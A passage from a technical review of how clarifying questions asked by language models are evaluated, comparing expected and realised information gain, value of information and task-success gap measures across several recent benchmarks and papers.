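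Weighting the animals by the model's own probabilities, instead of equally, did significantly worse. The researchers conclude that these probabilities are biased. But the test favors equal weights because it uses 15 arbitrarily chosen animals, whereas real users may well want the most common thing most of the time. In the running example, equal weights would raise the gain from the question about earnings to 1 bit, the same as for the question about length, because a reading with probability 0.1 would count as much as one with probability 0.9.

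In their second experiment, the model had to write a program, and its "questions" were test cases. It could ask the user to confirm a test, or give an input and ask for the right output. Predicting an answer meant running a sampled program on the test, which removed nearly all the guesswork. After four questions, models that had chosen by gain wrote correct programs more often, and questions about outputs could help more than questions to confirm. This fits the theory, since a question with *n* equally likely answers gains log₂ *n* bits. (The paper's formula for the maximum gain, log(|H|/n), is really the uncertainty that remains.)

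In the extreme case, the question with the highest gain would list every possible solution and ask the user to pick one. The researchers reject this as unfriendly to users and prefer questions that have few possible answers and split the solutions evenly, though this preference doesn't come from the formula. Their theory allows for a penalty for asking, but they set it to a constant in the experiments.

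### When nobody can list the interpretations

It isn't clear what a complete set of interpretations would look like for a request such as "Recommend some coffee shops". *CLAIM* avoids the need for one by measuring how much different models' answers disagree. Five language models answer the request, and a program groups the answers by meaning. *CLAIM* treats each group's share of the answers as its probability and uses the entropy of these shares as a proxy for uncertainty about the intent.

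To score a question, the pipeline generates a simulated reply, gives the request, question and reply to the same five models, and measures the entropy of their new answers. The information gain is the drop in entropy. Suppose the first five answers fall into groups of 2, 2 and 1, which gives an entropy of 1.52 bits. If four of the five models agree after the reply, the entropy falls to 0.72 bits, so the gain is 0.80 bits. The pipeline scores three candidate questions this way and keeps the best one as training data for a smaller model.

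This isn't quite an expected gain, because it uses a single simulated reply instead of averaging over the possible ones. A question could score well because of a lucky reply, and the gain can be negative if the reply makes the models disagree more. The measure is also coarse, because five answers allow only seven combinations of group sizes. Entropy can therefore take only seven values, and ties between questions must be common.

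Selecting by gain still made a large difference. The researchers trained one model on the selected questions and another on questions chosen without the gain. A judge model then checked whether each model asked about the type of information that the benchmark's makers had marked as missing. On one test set, the model trained with selection by gain did so 55% of the time, compared with 43% for the other model. On two other test sets, the figures were 72% compared with 51%, and 62% compared with 45%. On the first test set, the two models were about equally good at deciding whether to ask (80% correct compared with 78%), so the gain mainly improved what they asked.

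The evidence is indirect because it comes from models trained on the selected questions. But the marked type of information didn't come from the entropy calculation, so the improvement isn't just a result of checking the measure against its own output.

The method takes a lot of compute, with up to 25 model calls per request. It also depends on the assumption that the models' responses would agree if the request were fully specified, which is doubtful for open-ended tasks. Someone who explains exactly what kind of gift they need may still get five different good suggestions.

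### Two evaluations with guessing games

Guessing games are a convenient test of information gain because they have a definite hidden target and the only purpose of each question is to find it. In *GuessingGame* (Hutson, Vennemeyer and colleagues, 2025), one language model answered questions about a hidden everyday object, and another tried to identify it with at most 50 questions. Each condition had 858 games, one per object. The guesser got no list of candidates and could ask questions of any form, except trivial ones like "What is the object?"

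Free-form answers are hard to score, so the researchers tried two measures. In the first, another language model reads each question and answer and lists the concepts that the answer supports, such as "metal" or "kitchen appliance", and how strongly it supports each. A program then updates the probabilities of these concepts, and the gain is how far the probabilities move, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The second measure uses ConceptNet, a large database of everyday facts, to keep only the objects connected to the answer. The gain is log₂(number of objects before / number after).

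Both measures use the answer actually received, so neither is an expected gain. However, if the probabilities over the possible targets are proper, the average divergence over all possible answers equals the expected gain.

With Llama-3.3 70B as the guesser, games with higher average information gain were shorter. An increase of one standard deviation in gain was associated with a 43% shorter expected game on the concept measure and a 19% shorter one on ConceptNet. Of five question types, questions about where the object is found ranked last on the concept measure but second on ConceptNet. The guesser's win rates support the concept measure. It won 18% of its games when it could ask only about location, apart from direct guesses, and 36% when it could ask only about physical attributes.

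The 43% calls for caution because part of the link with game length may come from how the measure is calculated. Every concept is new at the start of a game, and the published formulas give new concepts a lot of weight. An answer that strongly supports one new concept and touches none of the old ones would gain about 27 bits, even though picking one object out of 858 takes less than 10. Short games consist mostly of these early turns, so their averages would be high even if their questions were no better. The formulas also make the concepts' probabilities sum to 1, although several concepts can be true at once, as with a metal kettle.

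The experiments with different instructions are better evidence that the form of the questions matters. With no restrictions on its questions, Llama won 39% of its games, and 94% of its questions allowed only a yes or no. It often made a series of near-identical guesses, asking whether the object came from Ohio, then New York, then Germany. When Hutson and colleagues stopped it from asking the same type of question twice in a row, it won 80% of its games. When they required open-ended questions, except for final guesses, it won 97% and needed about 8 questions per win instead of 23.

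*Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?* (Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira, 2026) uses a smaller game in which all the interpretations are known. The target is one of the world's 40 most populous cities, so the starting entropy is log₂ 40, or 5.32 bits. The guessing model asks yes/no questions for up to 30 turns. After each answer, another model removes the cities that no longer fit, and the information gain is the fall in entropy. The guessing model can see the remaining cities in half of the conditions and only the conversation in the other half. Each condition has 120 games.

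| Model | Sees the cities | Reasons before asking | Games won | Turns | Gain per turn (bits) | Total gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | No | 77% | 16.0 | 0.42 | 4.80 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | Yes | 100% | 8.9 | 0.65 | 5.32 |
| Qwen3-8B | No | No | 8% | 29.6 | 0.17 | 4.95 |
| Qwen3-8B | No | Yes | 94% | 15.8 | 0.41 | 5.32 |
| Qwen3-30B | Yes | No | 100% | 8.0 | 0.70 | 5.32 |
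| Qwen3-30B | Yes | Yes | 100% | 7.1 | 0.78 | 5.32 |
| Qwen3-30B | No | No | 10% | 29.1 | 0.14 | 3.81 |
| Qwen3-30B | No | Yes | 93% | 14.9 | 0.42 | 5.11 |

Reasoning helped most when the cities were hidden. That condition is closer to ordinary clarification, where the model has to work out for itself what the user might mean. (The larger model's results come from two separately trained versions, so reasoning may not be the only difference between them.)

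The average gain per turn mostly restates how long a game took, because every game that ends with a single city left has gained 5.32 bits in total. The total is more informative when a model loses. Without reasoning and without seeing the cities, Qwen3-8B gained 4.95 of the 5.32 bits on average but won only 8% of its games. Its questions had nearly identified the city, but it usually failed to name it, so a high gain doesn't show that the model used the information it obtained.

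Pedrozo and colleagues also examined the questions that the reasoning models considered but didn't ask. With the cities hidden, the larger model chose the candidate question with the highest information gain only 25% of the time, and the smaller one 19%. With the cities visible, the questions the larger model chose gained 0.77 bits on average, compared with 1.40 for its best candidates.

Much of this gap may come from hindsight rather than poor judgment. A yes/no question can't have an expected gain above 1 bit, so an average of 1.40 bits is only possible because the researchers computed the gains with the true answers. With 40 cities left, "Is it Tokyo?" gains all 5.32 bits if the city is Tokyo, but its expected gain before the answer is just 0.17 bits, so a sensible player would ask something else. A fairer test would compare the expected gains of the candidate questions, which is possible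 here because all the cities are known.

### Where the measure breaks

The set of interpretations can't be wrong when it consists of 40 known cities, but for a real request, a language model usually generates the set, and any reading it omits has no effect on the score. Even a perfectly aimed question has an expected gain of zero if the predicted reply is the same under every reading in the sample.

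*What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. If a model has information only about the 2016 film, its sample will contain only one reading. "Which film do you mean?" then scores zero, even though it is the right question for someone who grew up with the 1967 film.

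They use "world ambiguity" for the full set of valid readings and "model ambiguity" for the readings that a given model knows and can answer. They argue that a model should decide whether to ask based on model ambiguity, since it can't act on a reading it doesn't know. That may be sensible for choosing what to do, but it seems wrong for scoring a question. A user who means the 1967 film is better off being asked, even if the model then has to say that it doesn't know the answer.

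Models also miss readings of a question even when they can answer them correctly. Tang and colleagues asked models to list all the plausible answers to 100 ambiguous questions, then compared each list with the valid answers that the same model gave reliably when each reading was spelled out. GPT-5.5's list matched exactly for 35% of the questions and Qwen3-4B's for 15%, though some lists failed because they had extra answers, not missing ones. Sampling 50 separate answers instead of asking for a list lowered the share to 21% for GPT-5.5 and raised it to 25% for Qwen3-4B.

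Their own method repeats the listing and then checks each item. For every answer on the list, the model writes a version of the question that should lead to it, answers that version several times, and keeps the original answer only if it appears reliably. The check removes many false readings and only a few true ones, but it can't add readings missing from the list.

Sampling from several models can produce more interpretations of a request. In a benchmark where 88% of requests need clarification, *CLAIM* reports that repeated sampling from one model marked only 34% as unclear, while sampling once from each of five models marked 73%. But in two other benchmarks, the five models marked too many requests as unclear (78% when 62% needed clarification, and 61% when 50% did). Some of the extra disagreement probably didn't come from ambiguity in the requests.

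The weights can be wrong even when the set of readings is complete, because they are someone's estimate of what the user means, often the model's own. If a model assigns a 90% probability to "earnings" meaning salary, asking about it has an expected gain of 0.47 bits. If another model assigns 99%, the same question to the same user has an expected gain of only 0.08 bits. The more overconfident a model is, the less value it assigns to a question that could correct it. To compare models, an evaluator should therefore score all their questions with the same readings and weights, preferably ones that none of the models supplied. Any errors in those weights would then apply to every model.

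Near-duplicate readings distort both the number of readings and their weights. Suppose a model samples four definitions of earnings: "salary", "salary plus bonus", "pay including bonuses" and "total pay with any bonus". If a program treats these as four equally likely readings, the entropy is 2 bits. But the last three mean the same thing, and merging them gives two readings with probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75 and an entropy of 0.81 bits. The number of readings is now right, but the second has three times the weight of the first only because the model phrased it in three ways.

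Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, address both problems by grouping the readings by meaning, after which they can ask a language model how likely each group is. One of their examples is "Whose face is on the ten-dollar bill?", which is more likely to refer to the American bill than to the Canadian or Australian one. The entropy of these three readings is 1.58 bits with equal weights, but 0.57 bits if the American bill has probability 0.9 and the others 0.05 each.

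They also argue against estimating ambiguity from answers, as *CLAIM* does. If each reading leads to one answer and no two readings share an answer, the entropy over answers equals the entropy over readings, so generating the answers is unnecessary. Otherwise the estimate can be wrong. A model that knows only Scarlett Johansson may name her for both films, which hides a real ambiguity. It may also answer two wordings of the same reading differently, which suggests an ambiguity that isn't there.

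Nahum and colleagues tested this by using uncertainty scores to separate ambiguous requests from clear ones. They measured the chance, in percent, that a method ranks a random ambiguous request above a random clear one, so guessing would score 50. Their best method averaged 63.3 over three benchmarks, against 60.9 for methods that use answers. The improvement is small, and neither approach is good at the task. The test didn't involve choosing questions, so it supports their argument about gain only indirectly.

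Sometimes different readings lead to the same answer because the difference between them doesn't matter. If nobody in the database had received a bonus, the question about earnings would still gain 0.47 bits over interpretations but nothing over the resulting lists. The question wouldn't be well targeted, so in this case it is better to measure gain over answers. Nahum and colleagues reply that the difference may matter later in the conversation. The tallest building in the world may be the same whether one measures to the tip or to the highest occupied floor, but a follow-up question about its height would have two answers.

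## What the answer was worth: realised gain and value for the action

Expected information gain is a forecast, and it can be wrong. Once the user has replied, an evaluator who knows the correct result can measure the realised information gain, which is how far the reply moved belief towards that result.

In the earlier example, the request "list the top earners" has four interpretations, and the model gives a probability of 0.05 to the one where the user means salary plus bonus and wants ten names. If that is the true reading and the model asks about earnings, the user's answer raises its probability to 0.5, a realised gain of log₂(0.5/0.05), or 3.32 bits. If the user means salary, the answer to the same question raises the probability of the true reading from 0.45 to 0.5, a gain of only 0.15 bits.

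| Question | Gain if the user means salary | Gain if the user means salary plus bonus | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you want five people or ten? | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Do you mean salary alone, or salary plus bonus? | 0.15 | 3.32 | 0.47 |

The last column weights the users by the model's own probabilities, so it equals the expected gains. Errors in those probabilities can be seen only in the realised gain. If four in ten users actually mean salary plus bonus, the question about earnings will gain 1.42 bits on average, more than the question about length, but the model's forecast will still be 0.47 bits.

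### CIGAsk and its frozen reference model

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* turns realised gain into a training reward, as part of a method called CIGAsk. It needs no list of interpretations, only the correct answer *y\** and a reference model whose parameters stay fixed during training. The gain from a reply is

IG = log P(*y\** | conversation with the reply) − log P(*y\** | conversation without the reply)

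where P is the probability that the reference model gives to the correct answer. The model's question stays in both versions of the conversation. If its wording happens to hint at the answer, it gets no credit for that.

The researchers use natural logarithms, so they measure gain in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Suppose the reference model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.3 without the reply. A reply that raises this to 0.9 has a gain of ln(0.9/0.3), or 1.10 nats. A reply that leaves it at 0.3 has a gain of 0, and a misleading reply that lowers it to 0.15 has a gain of −0.69. The researchers limit each gain to between −0.5 and 2.0 nats and multiply it by 0.3, so the rewards for these replies would be 0.33, 0 and −0.15. The upper limit reduces the gain from rare, very informative replies, such as the 3.32 bits (2.30 nats) in the table above, which would count as 2.0 nats.

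CIGAsk adds this gain to the bonus for the decision to ask and a reward for correct final answers. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B this way and tested it on 1,952 examples from PACIFIC, a collection of questions about financial tables and texts. GPT-4o played the user. F1 here measures the word overlap between the model's final answer and the correct one.

| Method (all on Qwen2.5-7B) | F1 of all answers | F1 of answers after a question | Asked when the request was ambiguous | Asked when it was clear |
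|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 0.312 | – | 0% | 0% |
| Always asks first | 0.177 | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
| ReAct (a prompt that alternates reasoning and action) | 0.481 | 0.418 | 33% | 41% |
| Training on example conversations only | 0.581 | – | 0% | 0% |
| CIGAsk | 0.795 | 0.768 | 87% | 26% |

The model that always asked first did worse than the one that never asked, so an exchange with the user can lower a model's performance. Among other groups' methods that didn't need ambiguity labels at test time, the best scored 0.726 on a different base model, Gemma-2-9B. CIGAsk scored 0.774 on that base model, though the two evaluations followed different protocols.

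Information gain accounts for only part of CIGAsk's lead. F1 was 0.683 with neither the gain nor the bonus for asking at the right time, 0.736 with the gain alone, 0.744 with the bonus alone, and 0.795 with both. The gain therefore adds about 0.05 with or without the bonus.

Removing the gain also lowered the F1 of answers given after a question, from 0.768 to 0.700. But each version chose which requests to ask about, and the full version may have chosen easier ones. If 16% of the test requests are ambiguous, as in the dataset as a whole, then about 61% of the requests the full version asked about were clear, compared with 53% for the version without the gain, and clear requests may be easier to answer. The evidence from a smaller model, with 3 billion parameters, is stronger. Its versions with and without the gain asked at similar rates, but without the gain the F1 after a question dropped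 to nearly zero. Each result comes from a single training run.

When the model in training scored its own questions in place of the frozen reference model, overall F1 fell to 0.607 and F1 after a question fell to 0.359. The researchers suggest that the score drifts as the model changes, so the same reply no longer gets consistent credit.

### Gain towards the user's goal

An agent that changes orders or books flights may have no single correct answer to compare with, but a benchmark's makers can write down what the user wants. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, measure how much an exchange raises the probability of that written goal. They call this the Information Gain Reward:

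R = [log P(*G\** | *x*, *Q*, *A*) − log P(*G\** | *x*)] / *L*

Here *G\** is the text of the true goal, *L* is its length in tokens (words or pieces of words), *x* is everything that has happened so far, *Q* is the question and *A* is the reply. If the model doesn't ask, the reward is zero.

The mean reward reached about 0.15 after 200 training steps. For a goal of 40 tokens, that adds up to 6 nats, which makes the whole text about 400 times as probable. CIGAsk doesn't divide by length, so its gains are on a different scale from these rewards. The second term of this reward leaves out the question as well as the reply, so a question that names the right product could earn a reward even if the user's reply adds nothing.

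Deng and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to ask questions on behalf of other agents. The agents worked in a version of τ-Bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. After an agent used a tool, the small model could ask the user a question. According to the abstract, this improved the success rate "by 3.7%" with 0.3 extra steps. The increase is in percentage points, since the reported average over five agents rose from 23.6% to 27.3% of tasks.

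Even so, the reported gain seems slightly too high. The published results for the five agents average 27.0%, so the gain is about 3.4 points. This average gives the shop and the airline equal weight, although the shop has 115 tasks and the airline only 50. The gain was 1.4 points for the shop and 5.4 for the airline, or about 2.6 points overall if every task counts equally. The reported step counts do match the published results, at 24.6 without questions and 24.9 with them.

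Even good questions can improve success only slightly. One of the agents, Qwen3-8B, completed 15.4% of its tasks without questions, 17.8% with them, and only 18% when it was given the user's full intent at the start. The questions had therefore achieved nearly all the improvement that knowing the intent could bring, and most of the remaining failures had other causes.

The researchers also compared their reward with two alternatives, using the same agent. Training on a judge model's ratings of question quality gave 13.2%, and training on only the first term of the formula gave 12.8%, both below the 15.4% without any questions. The second result is puzzling because the removed term should cancel out during training, when the method compares several questions for the same situation with their average. The term is the same for all of those questions. The two versions may have treated the choice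 not to ask differently, or the result may be partly noise. Most of the difference came from the 50 airline tasks.

Unlike CIGAsk, this method uses the model in training to score its own questions. Deng and colleagues argue that the reward should reflect that model's beliefs, and they report that reward rose steadily without signs of collapse. So the failure in the CIGAsk experiment isn't inevitable, but a frozen model is still the safer choice for an evaluation, because two models' scores aren't comparable if the scorer changes with the model.

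### HotpotQA-FLM and the recovery of a missing fact

An evaluator can have a model do the task with and without the reply and compare the results, instead of measuring probabilities. *Learning and Evaluating Factual Clarification Question Generation Without Examples* (Toles, Huang and Yu, 2025) does this for missing facts rather than missing intentions. Its benchmark, HotpotQA-FLM, takes trivia questions that require several facts and deletes one of the facts. For example, answering "When was the composer of 'Persian Surgery Dervishes' born?" requires one fact that names the composer as Terry Riley and another that gives his date of birth. If the date is missing, a good question would be "When was Terry Riley born?"

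A second model then picks a reply from about 40 facts, most of them irrelevant, and a third model answers the trivia question with that fact added. The score is the share of the lost performance that the reply wins back:

recovery = 100 × (F1 with the reply − F1 without it) / (F1 with all the facts − F1 without the reply)

On 400 test examples, F1 was 53.0 with a fact missing and 71.7 with all the facts. Questions written by one of the researchers raised it to 68.8, recovering 84% of the difference.

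| Source of the questions | Recovery on 400 examples | Recovery on all 7,404 examples |
|---|---|---|
| One of the researchers | 84.4% | – |
| GPT-4o | 46.2% | 41.7% |
| Alexpaca | 39.1% | 37.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.8% | 26.9% |
| Repeater | 29.6% | 22.5% |

Alexpaca is Llama 3 8B after training on those of its own questions that had retrieved the missing fact. Repeater is a dummy that repeats the trivia question word for word. It still recovers more than a fifth of the loss, probably because the model that picks the reply tends to pick facts that share words with the question. Repeater beats Llama 3 on the 400 examples. These language models are from 2024, so we can infer little about current ones from their ranking, but Repeater's result matters for any measure of this kind, because without a dummy for comparison, a recovery of 25% would look like evidence of some skill.

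Recovering the deleted fact did not always improve the final answer. Alexpaca's questions recovered the fact 189 times and GPT-4o's 145 times, yet GPT-4o's improved the answer more often (80 times against 72). Scoring the questions against a list of known gaps would have ranked Alexpaca above GPT-4o.

### Value of information

The measures so far leave out how much a mistake matters. In the running example, suppose that misreading "earnings" gives the user a loss of 10 and that a wrong length gives a loss of 1. If the model doesn't ask, its best guess about earnings is salary, which is wrong one time in ten, so the expected loss is 0.1 × 10 = 1. Its guess about length is wrong half the time, so the expected loss is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

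The value of information is the expected improvement in the model's best action:

VoI(*q*) = Σ p(*a* | *q*) × (expected result of the best action after reply *a*) − (expected result of the best action now)

A clear reply about earnings removes the whole expected loss of 1, and a clear reply about length removes 0.5.

| Question | Expected information gain (bits) | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
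| Do you want five people or ten? | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Do you mean salary alone, or salary plus bonus? | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Could you clarify? | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Which font should the list use? | 0 | 0 |

The question about earnings is now worth twice as much as the one about length, although it carries less than half as many bits. The vague question is worth 0.05 because, in the example, one user in ten answers it by stating the length.

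The model can also use the value to decide when to stop asking. If each question means a loss of 0.7 to the user in time and annoyance, the model should ask about earnings and guess the length. If the loss is only 0.3, it should ask about both.

The ranking depends on how bad each mistake is and how mistakes combine. With these probabilities, the question about earnings is worth more only if misreading earnings is over five times as bad as getting the length wrong. Now suppose scoring is pass-or-fail, so that any mistake makes the list useless, a loss of 10. The model's best guess is then right with probability 0.45. Asking about length raises this to 0.9, which is worth 4.5, while asking about earnings raises it only to 0.5, which is worth 0.5, so the question about length is worth nine times as much.

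### Ranking questions by their value

Decision theorists had developed the idea of the value of information by the 1960s. *Learning to Ask Good Questions* (Rao and Daumé, 2018) applied it to clarifying questions on StackExchange, a network of sites where people ask for technical help. In its example, someone needs help with environment variables on Ubuntu. "What is the make of your wifi card?" is a poor question because the answer is unlikely to help. Asking whether the user runs a specific version of Ubuntu on a specific type of machine is also poor, because a "no" would rule out very little. "What version of Ubuntu do you have?" is better because it is easy to answer and any answer helps.

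"Learning to Ask Good Questions" ranks questions by expected value of perfect information. Its model multiplies the probability of each possible answer by the utility of the post with that answer added, then sums the products. It doesn't subtract the utility of the original post, but that doesn't affect the ranking.

The utility is only a stand-in for the benefit or harm to the user. Rao and Daumé collected about 77,000 posts, each with a question someone had asked and the answer. For each post, they took ten candidate questions, the original and nine from similar posts. They trained the utility model to score the original question and answer high and the other nine pairs low. The model therefore learned what people tend to ask and answer about a kind of post, without any information about whether the problem got solved.

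Ten experts judged the candidates for 500 posts, two experts per post. In 27.7% of cases, the model's top choice was a question that at least one expert had picked as best. The figure was 25.2% for a similar neural network without the value calculation and 17.5% for a random choice. When the researchers left out the original question, the differences between the neural models were no longer statistically significant. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that calculating value leads to better questions.

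It also shows that there is rarely a single best question. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the experts' agreement was only 0.15 on which question was best and 0.58 on which were valid. For about half of the posts, both experts accepted more than three of the ten questions.

### REVOIR and the choice between asking and acting

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, calculate the value from the quality of the model's own answers. Their method, REVOIR, needs no training. For an ambiguous factual question, it works as follows:

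1. A language model proposes five interpretations and weights each by how well it fits the conversation.
2. It writes five candidate questions and simulates the user's reply to each one under every interpretation.
3. For each simulated reply, it updates the weights, drafts an answer and rates how well the answer would serve the user.
4. It asks the best question if the expected rating, minus the cost of the exchange, is higher than the rating of the answer it could give now. Otherwise it answers.

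Each message has a length penalty based on a word budget, the number of words the user is willing to read or write. The penalty is zero up to that budget, then rises steadily, reaching 1 at twice the budget.

The researchers prove that expected information gain is a special case of this calculation, in which the reward is the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the user's true intent and asking questions carries no penalty. So information gain is the right measure if all that matters is how sure the model is of what the user meant. They also built a second version of their method, REIGN, that rewards this certainty instead of the quality of the answer, so comparing the two versions isolates the effect of rewarding answer quality.

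The test used CondAmbigQA, a collection of ambiguous factual questions with a set of possible intents for each. A judge model scored the final answers from 0 to 1. These are results for Llama-3.1-8B when its first answer ended the conversation:

| Method | Questions asked | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0 | 0.495 |
| REIGN, smallest budget | 2.0 | 0.526 |
| REIGN, largest budget | 9.1 | 0.536 |
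| REVOIR, smallest budget | 1.9 | 0.537 |
| REVOIR, largest budget | 5.6 | 0.553 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.541 |
| ReAct, selecting from 20 samples | 5.6 | 0.564 |
| ReAct, shown the correct answer | 0 | 0.619 |

REVOIR did better than REIGN at every budget, and with larger budgets it also asked far fewer questions. REIGN kept asking while the intent was uncertain, even when more certainty wouldn't have improved the answer. The margins are narrow, though, and the judge's choice matched people's in only 41 of the 57 pairs where people preferred one answer.

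The advantage over ordinary prompting is less clear on this model. ReAct with a single sample came within 0.003 of the REVOIR setting that asked a similar number of questions, and it used less than a sixth of the tokens. Selecting from 20 samples beat REVOIR, but used more than three times as many tokens as the REVOIR setting that used the most. REVOIR compares better on larger models. With GPT-5.4-mini, it scored higher than every version of ReAct. REIGN and a similar method came close to REVOIR but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

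A question is worth less if the user would volunteer the same information anyway. In another version of the test, users could correct a wrong answer. With a budget of 300 words to read and 150 to write, REVOIR asked 2.4 questions instead of 5.2 and received 1.2 corrections, so the combined total fell from 5.2 to 3.6. With the same budget, REIGN asked 7.8 questions instead of 8.2 and received 1.5 corrections, so its total rose from 8.2 to 9.3. At the smallest budget, REVOIR also asked fewer questions, but its total rose once corrections were included.

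The second benchmark, ADAPT, has an assistant prepare meals in a simulated kitchen for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. With examples of other users, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions on this benchmark, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. Without the examples, it satisfied 50–52%, about the same as an assistant that always asks, while asking an eleventh as many questions. REVOIR had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, while the other systems could ask along the way, which probably put it at a disadvantage. The main comparison doesn't include a version that uses information gain, so it is better evidence for the method as a whole than for choosing questions by value rather than by information gain.

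### Known answers, lucky replies and assumed costs

Even a perfect question produces almost no gain if the reference model already gives the correct answer a high probability. If that probability is 0.98 before the reply, the gain can't exceed about 0.02 nats. In HotpotQA-FLM, deleting a fact lowered the F1 of GPT-4o by only 9.2 points, compared with 22.0 for Flan-T5-Large, a much weaker model. Toles and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o had memorised much of Wikipedia, and they use a small model to measure recovery. Even with the small model, only about 28% of the examples had an available reply that could improve the result. In the others, the facts might overlap, or the model might reach the right answer by a shortcut.

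A weak reference model brings the opposite problem. If it can't do the calculation the task requires, knowing which year the user meant won't make the correct answer much more probable. A zero is fair when the score is meant to show what the question was worth to a particular assistant that already knows the answer, because the question was useless to that assistant. But it is misleading as a measure of how well the question was aimed, and for that purpose an evaluator would do better to compute the gain with several reference models.

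A question can also improve the answer by luck. When the researcher's questions in HotpotQA-FLM drew some fact other than the deleted one, the final answer still improved in 11.1% of cases, compared with 32.5% when they drew the deleted fact. A vague question can also have a high realised gain if the user volunteers details it didn't ask for, which is why both *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* and Deng and colleagues instructed their simulated users to withhold such details.

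Bad luck is just as much of a problem. In the running example, asking about earnings avoids a loss of 10 for one user in ten and changes nothing for the other nine, so in most single conversations the more valuable question will look like a waste of the user's time. An evaluator can reduce the effect of luck by putting the same question to simulated users with different intents and averaging the results, but that again requires a set of possible intents and their probabilities.

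A further difficulty with the value of information is that someone has to set the penalty for asking. In REVOIR, the penalties come from word budgets, and changing the budget raised the average number of questions with Llama-3.1-8B from 1.9 to 5.6. On ADAPT, where satisfying every preference is worth 1, the researchers set the penalty for a question to 0.0005 because the older systems did not account for one.

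The reward also rests on an assumption about what users value. On CondAmbigQA, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite answering directly, with some reasoning, scored higher than any method that asked questions. When asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, it listed the actors from several versions of the film. The judge didn't deduct points for length or for readings the user hadn't meant, so a clarifying question could add little to the score. A user who wanted one name might have valued the question more.

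If the right penalty for asking a question is unknown, we can vary it and see when the ranking of methods changes. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues do this by subtracting a penalty for each clarification from the correctness score. When the first answer ends the conversation, REVOIR scores higher than the other methods they compare once the penalty exceeds 0.008 per question. Below that, selecting from 20 ReAct samples can do better. But by the published figures for Llama-3.1-8B, answering directly beats every listed setting of REVOIR if the penalty is more than about 0.022 per question.

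## Task success after the answer

A clarifying question should lead to a better result, and an evaluator can test this directly by letting the model ask, supplying the answers, and checking whether it completes the task correctly. But an evaluator can learn little about the questions from the success rate alone. If a model completes 67% of its tasks after asking, it might have completed 65% by guessing, in which case the questions were nearly useless. Or the tasks might be so hard that nobody could do better than 67% even with perfect information.

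To tell these cases apart, an evaluator can run the same solver on the same tasks under three conditions:

- the solver has only the request;
- the solver also has the model's questions and the answers to them;
- the solver has the answer to every ambiguity on the reference list.

The condition without questions shows how far guessing gets, and the condition with everything resolved shows roughly what good questions could achieve. The share of the gap that the model's questions close is

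share = (success with the model's questions − success with no questions) / (success with everything resolved − success with no questions)

On AmbiTab-Bird, a dataset of database requests, the solver succeeds on 26.3% of tasks without clarification, 66.7% after its questions are answered, and 86.2% when everything is resolved. The questions close (66.7 − 26.3) / (86.2 − 26.3), or about 67%, of the gap. It would be unfair to blame the questions for the 13.8% of tasks that the solver fails even when everything is resolved.

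Toles and colleagues used the same ratio as their recovery score for missing facts, but calculated it from F1 instead of success. Trinh and colleagues also compared all three conditions in HiL-Bench, but a single model asks the questions and does the work, so a better result may come from asking better questions or from doing the work better.

### AmbiTab and its fixed solver

In AmbiTab, Ghoroghchian and colleagues separate the two skills. The benchmark has 8,380 tasks from six datasets of ambiguous database requests. For each task, a solver writes an SQL query, and running it shows whether the result is right.

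The datasets create ambiguity in different ways. For AmbiTab-Bird, a language model rewrote clear requests so that they had several readings. AmbiTab-EW-Bird omits hints that came with the original requests, such as what a term means. AmbiTab-Ambrosia and AmbiTab-AmbiQT start from requests with several known readings and make each reading a separate task. AmbiTab-TACO leaves out which table or value the user means. AmbiTab-BIRD-Interact adapts an earlier interactive benchmark with much more complex queries.

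In the main experiment, a small model, Qwen3-8B, asks questions one at a time, up to two more than the number of ambiguities in the task. A simple program plays the user. It matches the words of each question against the listed ambiguities and returns a stored answer, so it can't add extra help. A larger model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, then reads the conversation and writes the query. Because this solver is always the same, any difference in success between two askers comes from their conversations, apart from random variation. In the condition where every ambiguity is resolved, a script asks what the user means by each ambiguous term.

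| Dataset | Tasks | No questions | Model's questions answered | Everything resolved | Share of gap closed | Ambiguity recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbiTab-Bird | 664 | 26.3% | 66.7% | 86.2% | 67% | 74.9% |
| AmbiTab-EW-Bird | 2,537 | 48.2% | 72.4% | 80.7% | 74% | 71.5% |
| AmbiTab-Ambrosia | 2,670 | 22.2% | 35.0% | 42.1% | 64% | 71.7% |
| AmbiTab-AmbiQT | 1,722 | 33.5% | 56.3% | 73.7% | 57% | 58.3% |
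| AmbiTab-BIRD-Interact | 600 | 7.9% | 9.7% | 10.1% | 82% | 57.7% |

On the 187 tasks of AmbiTab-TACO, questions raised success from 23.9% to 72.8%, which closed at least 74% of the gap.

AmbiTab-BIRD-Interact has the highest share in the table, 82%, although the questions barely improved task success there. The whole gap is 2.2 percentage points, or about 13 tasks out of 600, and repeated runs of the same condition vary by 0.3 to 0.7 points, so the 82% means very little. The gap is small because the solver gets nine in ten of these queries wrong even when it is given the user's intended meaning. The questions were no worse than elsewhere. The asker found 58% of the ambiguities on both this dataset and AmbiTab-AmbiQT, but the answers raised success by 2 points here and by 23 points on AmbiTab-AmbiQT. A share should therefore always be reported with the size of the gap, and when the gap is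 close to zero, only precision and recall can show whether the questions were good.

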